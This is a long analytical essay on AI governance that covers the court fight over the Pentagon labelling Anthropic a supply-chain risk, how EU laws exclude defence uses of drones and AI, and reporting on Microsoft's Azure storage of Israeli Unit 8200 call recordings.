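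The judges also disagreed about procedure and free speech. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, since nothing urgent prevented it. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly, and noted that Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March and replied, and that Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority also held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin's account explains more of the evidence. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, which supports the majority, but it had also kept its two limits for years without penalty, and Michael's assessment listed its conduct in the press as a reason.

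Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

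The majority has a serious argument from the text. Congress had the 2010 definition available when it wrote the 2018 one, and it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But AI companies routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading almost every AI supplier manipulates its product. The main protection left is the secretary's judgment that exclusion is necessary, which courts are reluctant to question. Henderson's reading seems closer to the law's purpose. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

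The rulings differ more on the facts and the Constitution than on the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. Its decision keeps the designation under the 2018 law in force.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had separately appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

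### The case for each side

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses force but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Nor should a commander have to wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an attack, yet Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits.

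Other companies also used Claude in their products, so if the Pentagon had let its own agreement lapse, Claude would have remained in software the Pentagon bought from contractors. The majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every use. Lin had rejected the government's argument about subcontractors a month earlier, because Michael had not mentioned this problem in his assessment and ordinary procurement rules already seemed to deal with it.

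Anthropic says it knows how its models fail and should be free not to sell them for work they cannot do safely. Amodei told the Pentagon that he accepted its authority over military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Besides ending a sale, a security designation marks a domestic company as a danger to its own country and pushes other customers to leave. If officials can use it to win a dispute over contract terms, suppliers will learn not to tell officials what their products cannot do.

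These positions are easier to reconcile than they appear from the lawsuits. Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers. He could have rejected Anthropic's limits, bought from another supplier, and required contractors to phase Claude out of military work without calling the company a security risk. Anthropic would have had no veto, and other suppliers would have had less reason to fear speaking up.

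### Purchased data and the meaning of "lawful"

Anthropic's limit on surveillance mattered because it covered some practices that American law allows. For example, the government can legally buy a great deal of personal data. Phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records to advertisers, investors and governments.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over a person's past location records. The court did not decide whether agencies may buy similar data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including Americans', and that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this. Its staff needed special permission to search the Americans' records and had received it five times in two and a half years. The National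 Security Agency later confirmed that it bought some records of internet traffic inside the United States.

Defence intelligence staff who buy data about Americans need an authorised purpose, and Pentagon procedures restrict how they keep and share it. But the procedures count information as publicly available if the public can buy it, which makes it easier to collect. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not vote on the bill.

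Until recently, the amount of work involved was itself a limit on surveillance. If an analyst needed, say, half an hour to reconstruct one person's movements from raw location data, doing so for a million people would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 analysts working for a year. A language model could do much of this work in parallel. Amodei made a similar point when he wrote to Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans".

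An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets the Pentagon use purchased data in roughly any way its own lawyers consider legal. The clause gives it similar freedom with autonomous weapons, because the main American limits on them are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement. Tillipman contrasts the two companies' terms in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits to existing laws and policies, which the government interprets. After protests from users and technology workers, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman notes that "intentionally" may exempt a search for foreign agents that also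 turns up details about Americans. Whether the ban covers purchased data depends on how the full agreement defines surveillance.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. This restriction may be the stronger protection, because it covers the agencies known to have bought Americans' data and does not depend on the meaning of "surveillance". The rest of the Pentagon can still use the system.

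Google and xAI also had AI agreements with the Pentagon. Their contracts should by now contain the "any lawful use" clause too, unless the Pentagon made exceptions to the January memorandum. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but this is a competitor's guess and weak evidence of xAI's actual terms.

### What the dispute cost

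Anthropic's largest loss figures are forecasts. It told Lin that if the bans stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says it has already lost billions in business. The losses documented in the California case are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

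The dispute also affected other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

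Civilian agencies lost a tool that many of them had just adopted. The Treasury removed Claude within a week, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons ordered its teams to pause work that used it. Lin's March order blocked Trump's ban, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. Contractors therefore remained subject to the designation for months, even though the ban was blocked.

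The Pentagon does not appear to have published what it spent on replacing Claude, and it is unclear how far the removal went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place, which she attributed to her order. The military kept using Claude in a war, and by April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Phasing out even a risky product can be sensible because sudden removal has its own dangers, but it is much harder to explain why an agency inside the Pentagon would adopt a new model from a supposed saboteur.

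### Contracts as a substitute for legislation

Tillipman argues that the United States has been settling questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons through private contracts that were never meant for that purpose. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may never see the full text. The company and the Pentagon can also agree to change it without a vote or a hearing.

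Contracts can be faster than legislation. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days and announced the surveillance amendment by 2 March, three days after the original agreement. The House bill on purchased data failed to become law after years of debate. A supplier also understands its model better than most legislators do, and can write limits that fit the model's weaknesses.

The claim that contracts are enforceable is weaker. Under standard federal contracts, a supplier that objects to an order must usually keep working and seek money later. Many AI deals reportedly use other transaction agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules and give the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. Claude also reached Maven through Palantir, so the relevant terms may be in an agreement between Anthropic and Palantir. Anthropic could not see how the military used its model, so it might not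 have known of a breach. It could try to withdraw Claude, but according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, officials were prepared to use government powers to keep the model until they had a replacement.

Technical controls can stop misuse that contract terms fail to prevent. OpenAI says it runs its models only in the cloud, controls access to them, and can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. If so, it can stop misuse as it happens. It also has much more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic ever had, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear of interruption. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's controls would prevail if they blocked a lawful use. She notes that Hegseth, in his memorandum, asks for models without usage limits that could hinder lawful military work.

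She wrote in March, before either ruling, and the Washington decision strengthens her argument. A supplier that insists on a limit, or builds one into its model, now risks a designation as well as a lost sale. Officials would still interpret any new legislation, often in secret, and the Washington case depended on how broadly the Pentagon could read an existing statute, the 2018 law. But a new statute would bind every supplier equally, so a company could not win business by dropping a limit that its rivals kept.

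Legislation is a better way to limit surveillance than a contract, because the Americans whose data the Pentagon buys are not parties to the contract and cannot enforce it. Contractual limits are worth having until Congress acts, but the government is trying to remove them from civilian work too. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

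## European Union law: where civilian rules stop and defence begins

American limits on military AI rest largely on contracts and on directives that the Pentagon can rewrite. The European Union has binding laws on AI, personal data, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and they cover many of the companies that European armies depend on. But each law excludes defence differently, so a product can fall under some of the laws and outside others, and the laws that apply to it can change when it passes from one user to another.

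Five EU laws matter most here. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data. NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*) requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Critical Entities Resilience directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2557*) covers non-cyber threats to essential services, such as storms and sabotage. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes manufacturers responsible for the security of software and connected devices.

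### How the five exclusions differ

| Law | Key words of the exclusion | What it turns on | When the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Purpose | Bans since February 2025; high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR | "an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law" | Activity | Since May 2018 |
| NIS2 | "public administration entities that carry out their activities in" defence and related areas | User | National laws were due in October 2024 |
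| Critical Entities Resilience directive | The same words as NIS2 | User | National laws were due in October 2024; company duties start later |
| Cyber Resilience Act | "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" | Product | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |

The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that analyses footage for an army is outside the law, at least for that work. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells one system to both armies and hospitals must comply with the Act, although the armies need not follow the Act when they use the system. The Union amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the exclusion, as the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* shows.

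Whether NIS2 applies depends more on the type of organisation than on what it is doing at the time. According to the directive's preamble, the exclusion covers public bodies that work "predominantly" in security, defence or law enforcement, but not those with only a marginal connection to these areas. A defence ministry is therefore excluded, but a transport ministry with a small security unit is not. A private company is covered even if it works for the army. Its government may exempt it from the security and reporting duties, but only for its defence work or for services it provides exclusively to excluded bodies.

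Some of these exclusions grew during negotiations. The Commission's original text, reproduced in *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), excluded products "developed exclusively" for military or national security use. The final law added "or modified", so it also excludes a version of a civilian product that a manufacturer has adapted for an army. The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote, records that negotiators added an exclusion clause to the resilience directive, in line with the Council's mandate.

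### The treaty basis

The Union has only the powers its member states have given it. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each state, and the preamble to the AI Act cites this article as a reason for excluding military AI. According to the preamble, public international law is also the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force. That is reasonable for decisions about attacks, but the law of war has little to do with how soon a manufacturer must repair a camera or how long an army may keep footage from a training flight at home.

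Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to disclose information if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests. NIS2, the resilience directive and the Cyber Resilience Act all contain a similar rule. Such rules can limit what a regulator learns, even about a company the law covers.

The treaties leave the Union some room to act on defence. The European Parliament's *EDIP Regulation*, the text of a provisional deal on a European defence industry programme, relies partly on the Union's powers over the internal market and industry. The programme supports the production and supply of military equipment. In June 2025 the Commission also proposed a "defence readiness" package, including a 60-day limit for granting permits to defence projects and simpler procurement. These measures should help states build and buy drones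 faster, but they are not designed to settle who checks a drone's software or data afterwards, so the gaps between the five laws would remain.

### One drone and three users

Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera drone to a company that runs a power grid. The drone follows transmission lines, and its software marks damaged equipment and people near the pylons. The manufacturer then sells the same model to an army, which later lends a few to the police to watch a demonstration. (The drone has no EU aviation certificate. If it had one, it would fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.)

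| Law | Grid operator | Army | Police borrowing from the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Applies, with heavier duties if the AI has a safety function | Does not apply to defence use | Applies again |
| GDPR | Applies to footage of identifiable people | Does not apply to military operations | A separate EU directive on police data applies |
| NIS2 | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Critical Entities Resilience directive | Applies if the state has named the operator as critical | Does not apply | Does not apply |
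| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer has duties | The same duties for the standard model, none for a version modified only for defence | Depends on which version the army lends |

The grid operator has the most obligations. Under the GDPR, it needs a lawful reason to film people and must not keep the footage longer than necessary. Under NIS2, it must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, including the drone's manufacturer.

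How the AI Act applies to the operator depends on what the software is for. AI used as a safety component in electricity supply is high-risk, so it is subject to requirements on testing, data quality and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, bases this classification on the purpose the provider intends. Software meant to prevent fires by finding overheated parts would probably count as a safety component, but software meant only to make inspections more efficient would not. Aviation rules would mostly govern a separate program that steers the same drone away from obstacles.

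When the army is the user, only the Cyber Resilience Act may still apply, and only to the manufacturer. If the army buys the standard model, the manufacturer has the same duties to handle flaws and warn users as it does for the grid operator's drones. If the manufacturer fits a military radio solely for the army, the Act probably does not cover that version, even though the camera and most of the code are the same. The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act's scope in July, according to MLex's *Manufacturers, software developers, others receive EU Cyber Resilience Act guidance* (2026).

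Armed forces still have to follow national law. Germany, for example, applies the GDPR's rules to data processing outside the scope of EU law unless a German statute provides otherwise. The preambles to NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act encourage governments to secure excluded bodies and products to a similar standard. But preambles do not create duties, so protection can vary across the 27 member states.

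When the police borrow the drone, the AI Act applies because the drone's purpose has changed. The Act's preamble makes the new user responsible for ensuring that the system complies. That could be difficult if the manufacturer built this version only for defence and never wrote the documents the Act requires.

The Act bars the police from using the drone's camera for live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they need national legislation that permits it and prior authorisation from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. The army could use the same software in the same place for a genuine defence purpose without meeting any of these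 conditions.

The ban on live facial recognition already applies, but the police would have longer to meet the high-risk rules, which start on 2 December 2027 for policing systems. If a system intended for public authorities is already on the market or in service by then, its providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes its design first.

NIS2 still does not apply when the police use the drone, because it excludes them too. If the army lends them its modified version, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply either, because it excludes that product regardless of who flies it. The police must still keep personal data secure under the directive on police data, but the manufacturer has no duty under EU law to repair the drone or report its flaws. This gap seems accidental, because using a police drone above a demonstration does not require military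 secrecy. The army could close the gap by requiring in the purchase contract that the modified version also meet the Cyber Resilience Act's standards.

### Data the state collects and data it demands from companies

The GDPR's boundary is harder to find than the others because its main exclusion does not mention defence. The exclusion covers activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the EU Court of Justice has had to decide what that means. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the Court limited the exclusion to activities intended to safeguard national security or activities in the same category. Being part of the state does not in itself exempt a public body. The GDPR therefore probably covers an army's ordinary payroll but not its reconnaissance footage.

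The most important distinction is who handles the data. In *Privacy International* (2020), the court examined a British law that let the government order telecoms companies to send bulk records of people's communications and locations to the intelligence agencies. The court rejected Britain's argument that this was a national security matter and so outside EU law. The companies were processing the data, so EU law applied even though the state had ordered the processing for security reasons. The court also held that EU law did not allow such general and indiscriminate transfers.

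On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep communications data. It accepted that a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, subject to independent review. It also said that when a state collects data directly, without imposing duties on a company, the collection is governed by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, along with the EU directive on police data where it applies.

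Both cases mainly concerned EU rules on the privacy of electronic communications, but the court applied the same reasoning to the GDPR. If an army films a valley with its own drone and stores the footage on its own computers, the GDPR does not apply. If the government orders the grid operator to hand over all its footage of the valley, the operator's handover must comply with EU law. The army's later use of that footage for defence is again outside the GDPR.

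The distinction gives companies and courts a chance to object before the data passes to the military. But it has little to do with how intrusive the surveillance is, since the people in the valley lose the same privacy in both cases. A government with enough drones can also avoid the stricter rules by doing the filming itself. The distinction is less clear when an army rents storage from a company, an issue behind the complaint over Israeli military data on Microsoft's European servers.

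### A flaw that exposes data and cuts the power

Suppose the grid operator discovers an intrusion at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The intruder used a flaw in the drone's video software to copy footage of people in their gardens, then entered the operator's control network through the same connection and cut off power to a town.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | By when | If an army is the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
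| NIS2 | Grid operator | National cyber response team or regulator | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | No duty |
| GDPR | Grid operator | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | Authority in 72 hours if possible; people without undue delay | No duty for military operations |
| Critical Entities Resilience directive | Operator named as critical | National authority for critical entities | First notice in 24 hours, detailed report within a month if relevant | No duty |
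| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; also users | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | The same duty for the standard model, none for a version modified only for defence |
| AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, or two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty |

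Not all of these duties apply yet. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of their other duties begin. This duty covers products already on the market. States had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical entities, whose duties start ten months after the state notifies them. An operator notified in mid-August would have until mid-June 2027. The AI Act's reporting duty has little practical effect until the high-risk rules start. Even then, it might not apply to this incident, because the fault is in the video software and not obviously in the AI.

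If the manufacturer learns of the flaw at the same time as the operator, the two companies must send up to five reports by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The operator sends two under NIS2 and one under the GDPR, and the manufacturer sends two under the Cyber Resilience Act. Final reports bring the total to seven. That is a lot of paperwork for engineers trying to restore power, but the reports serve different purposes. The data protection authority needs to know whose gardens were in the footage, and the cyber response team needs the technical details to warn others.

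The resilience directive does not apply to matters that NIS2 covers, so this operator would probably not need to file a separate report under the resilience directive. The cyber authorities must pass reports from critical entities to the officials responsible for resilience. If the intruder had crashed the drone into a transformer instead, it would be less clear which law took precedence, and a careful operator would notify both authorities.

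NIS2 also requires the authority to reply to the operator, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and to offer advice on limiting the damage if the operator asks. As written, the civilian rules link the companies, the cyber authorities and the resilience officials fairly well. How well this works depends on national law, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 states that they had not fully put NIS2 into law.

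Suppose the same intruder attacks the army's drones first. None of the five laws requires the army to tell the manufacturer, the cyber agency or the people in the footage. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily, and national rules may require a report inside the defence ministry. But if the army says nothing, the grid operator will keep flying a drone with a flaw that an enemy already knows how to exploit.

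Information passes more easily from civilian users to the army. If the intruder attacks the grid operator first and the manufacturer finds out, the manufacturer must inform affected users, including an army with the standard model. The army receives this warning without having to report attacks itself. But if it bought a modified version with the same faulty video software, it has no legal right to the warning. A broad exclusion can therefore make the army less safe too.

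Even the details of a manufacturer's report can stay within one country for a time. If the manufacturer indicates that sharing them would harm a state's essential interests, the national response team can at first give ENISA only general information. ENISA can recommend full disclosure if it sees a risk to the wider market. This is a sensible way to handle a secret flaw, and it suggests that armies could also report flaws without making them public.

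### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several digital laws. It would create a single entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could file the incident reports required by NIS2, the GDPR, the resilience directive and some other laws. The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. The AI amendments that became law in July 2026 came from a separate bill and did not create the entry point.

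The Cyber Resilience Act already provides for a similar platform, also run by ENISA, but only for reports about products. The Commission wants the new entry point to build on it. The grid operator would then not have to find several portals and type the same facts into each one during a power cut. It might still have to file more than one report, because the deadlines and the information required would still differ. A single system that holds details of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires ENISA to protect its platform and to limit access to such details to those who need them, and the larger system would need at least as much protection.

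Reporting channels are also fragmented outside Europe. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, find that duties to report AI incidents often run through channels set up under other laws. A single entry point can make such channels easier to use, but it does not create a duty to report, so it would change nothing for the army in the example.

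The savings are hard to judge. The Commission said in 2025 that its digital simplification measures could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers much more than incident reporting, so it does not measure the cost of overlapping rules. The July Digital Omnibus on AI acknowledges that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected, but attributes this to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Overlap is therefore only part of the problem, and merging the forms would not have made the standards available sooner.

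### The case for and against the exclusions

The need for secrecy is probably the best reason for the exclusions. Under NIS2, authorities may have to share a serious cross-border incident with other affected states and ENISA. If an army reported during a war that its reconnaissance drones were leaking their positions, each additional recipient would increase the chance that the enemy found out. The exclusions also keep defence decisions with governments that answer to national parliaments and voters. A market regulator in another country lacks the mandate and knowledge to decide what risks an army should accept.

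*Legal Aspects of Application of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University (Sokol, 2024), argues that the Union cannot deprive security institutions of AI they need without leaving its members vulnerable. This is a serious concern in Lithuania, which borders both Russia and Belarus. The thesis offers a good argument against making an army wait for a civilian certificate before using a new drone, but a weaker one against telling the manufacturer about a flaw afterwards, because that need not delay any flights.

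One argument against broad exclusions is that armies and civilians now share suppliers. Privacy International's *Key Concerns Regarding Governance in the Era of Militarisation of Tech* notes that one contractor, such as Palantir, may support a war, deliver humanitarian aid and manage health data. The charity, which also brought the 2020 court case, argues that laws built on a strict division between military and civilian technology no longer fit. Dual-use rules do not fill the gap, because they mainly control exports and, with few exceptions, do not cover cloud services. Data protection authorities often lack the powers or staff to supervise private security companies.

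The charity cites Corsight AI, an Israeli company whose facial recognition was first tested in harsh environments such as war zones and later promoted by the company for pandemic uses such as checking whether people wore masks. Under the EU's purpose test, the AI Act would cover such a product once someone offered it for civilian use in Europe. But regulators would see a finished system, and might learn little about the people whose faces were used to test it.

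The GDPR still applies to hospitals and grid operators during a war, so Privacy International is less convincing when it suggests that such exclusions limit data protection law to peacetime. The charity's victory in court also shows that companies can remain bound even when they act on a government's orders for national security. The gap in the law is partial, but it is still serious where military and civilian users depend on the same code or building.

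The need for secrecy justifies protecting the details of military operations, but not exempting a whole product because the manufacturer changed its radio, particularly when a confidential channel for reporting flaws already exists. A narrower exclusion could leave the army free to decide how it uses the drone while keeping the manufacturer responsible for code that it also sells to civilians. The army would lose some control over when a flaw became known, and might have to stop using a drone while the manufacturer repaired it. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the same flaw could cut off a town's electricity.

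A European data centre that serves both an army and a hospital, as the Gulf sites might have done, is still covered by NIS2, so the regulator can inspect its backup power and require the company to report a serious failure. But the company need not reveal information about its military work if disclosure would harm essential security interests, so the regulator may not know that the building is a likely target. NIS2 does not require the defence ministry to tell the regulator either.

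## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: surveillance data stored in another jurisdiction

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, mostly in data centres in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and seven weeks after the report it cut off the unit's access to some services, but the unit had already moved data elsewhere.

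### The archive and its uses

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, written by a partner of the Guardian, draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Azure allowed it to store the calls of millions of people. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

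The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio. The Journal, an Irish news site, puts the share held in Ireland at about 1%, and some data was also stored in Israel. Nobody has counted the recordings. The estimate in hours is converted from the storage total at about 57 megabytes an hour, roughly the rate of a music file, and phone recordings can be much smaller. Dozens of Israeli army units also bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, so the true number of hours could be well above or below 200 million.

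Three intelligence sources told +972 that the archive had helped to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) cites the same reporting that officers used the calls, alongside AI targeting tools, to find bombing targets. This is decision support, since people still chose the targets, but it is unclear how much AI was used on these recordings. An AP investigation, which Fortune summarises, found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, though that figure covers far more than this archive.

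Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. Both accounts are believable, because an archive of almost everyone's calls will contain evidence of some real plots and embarrassing information about nearly anyone.

### What Microsoft and Israel have confirmed

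Microsoft has confirmed that Israel's defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. It has not confirmed that the stored files were phone calls, how many there were, or that anyone used them to choose targets. Microsoft said only that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, so SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* overstates the findings when it reports that the company's review had confirmed mass surveillance.

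When the story appeared, Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military told +972 that legally supervised agreements govern its work with civilian companies and that it acts in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found weeks later, unless the military did not consider renting storage to be help.

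### Investigating files that nobody may open

An earlier Microsoft review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, found no evidence that the company's technology had harmed people in Gaza, according to Ynet's *Microsoft aided Israel’s hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians*. After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to examine the new allegations (Microsoft, 2025).

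The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to read their content in such inquiries. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff on 25 September that the review relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also thanked the Guardian, some of whose sources "had information we could not access".

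Business records such as bills still show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it runs. If an account holds thousands of terabytes and buys large amounts of speech transcription, it probably contains recordings. But the bill does not show who was recorded or why, and Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance depends on both. It would list the calls as audio whether they came from 10,000 suspects, which Microsoft's terms might allow, or from a whole population, which the terms would prohibit.

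According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Asking the ministry to explain the files made sense because no other party could read them.

Some employees may have known much earlier. An intelligence source told +972 that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but could easily guess once they heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* relays a report that several managers in the subsidiary's government division have since left. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the final summary does not mention these departures.

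According to the summary, Microsoft will look more closely at how it handles security clearances in certain countries. The summary gives no reason, but an employee with a foreign government's clearance may learn what a customer is storing and be legally unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft has also added a channel through which employees can report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they choose, and is changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them. The change to contract review looks more useful than the reporting channel, because Microsoft can ask a customer questions before a sale without relying on an employee to break a secrecy law.

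### The services withdrawn and the data that left

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to the June summary, Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, Azure and AI services such as translation, so the cut-off ended one reported use while most of its services to the ministry continued.

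The recordings were probably gone by then. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, alleges that a bulk transfer from Europe to Israel began the day after the Guardian's report, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). Microsoft employees cited in another complaint, by the campaign group Eko, allege that the company helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports. Microsoft disputes this, saying that customers control their own data and that the customer in this case moved its data in August, according to Particle News' summary of the coverage, *Irish regulator assessing complaints over Microsoft’s role in Israeli surveillance*.

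The data's final destination is unknown. Microsoft's summary cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to "a competing cloud platform" but does not name the platform.

### The complaint in Ireland

Both groups went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in early December 2025. The commission is Microsoft's lead regulator because the company's European headquarters is in Ireland, even though most of the data was in the Netherlands. The ICCL represents Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank, among others. It argues that Microsoft's Irish company facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide by processing the data, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft’s work for IDF*.

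The commission has to decide whether Microsoft Ireland broke the GDPR, not whether anyone committed genocide. That question raises three difficulties.

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. On the reported facts, the Israeli military was the controller and Microsoft the processor. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a controller outside the EU does not come under the GDPR merely by hiring a processor inside it. The processor still has its own duties under the GDPR, whatever the nationality or residence of the people in the recordings. The Irish commission therefore has a much stronger claim to jurisdiction over Microsoft than over the Israeli military.

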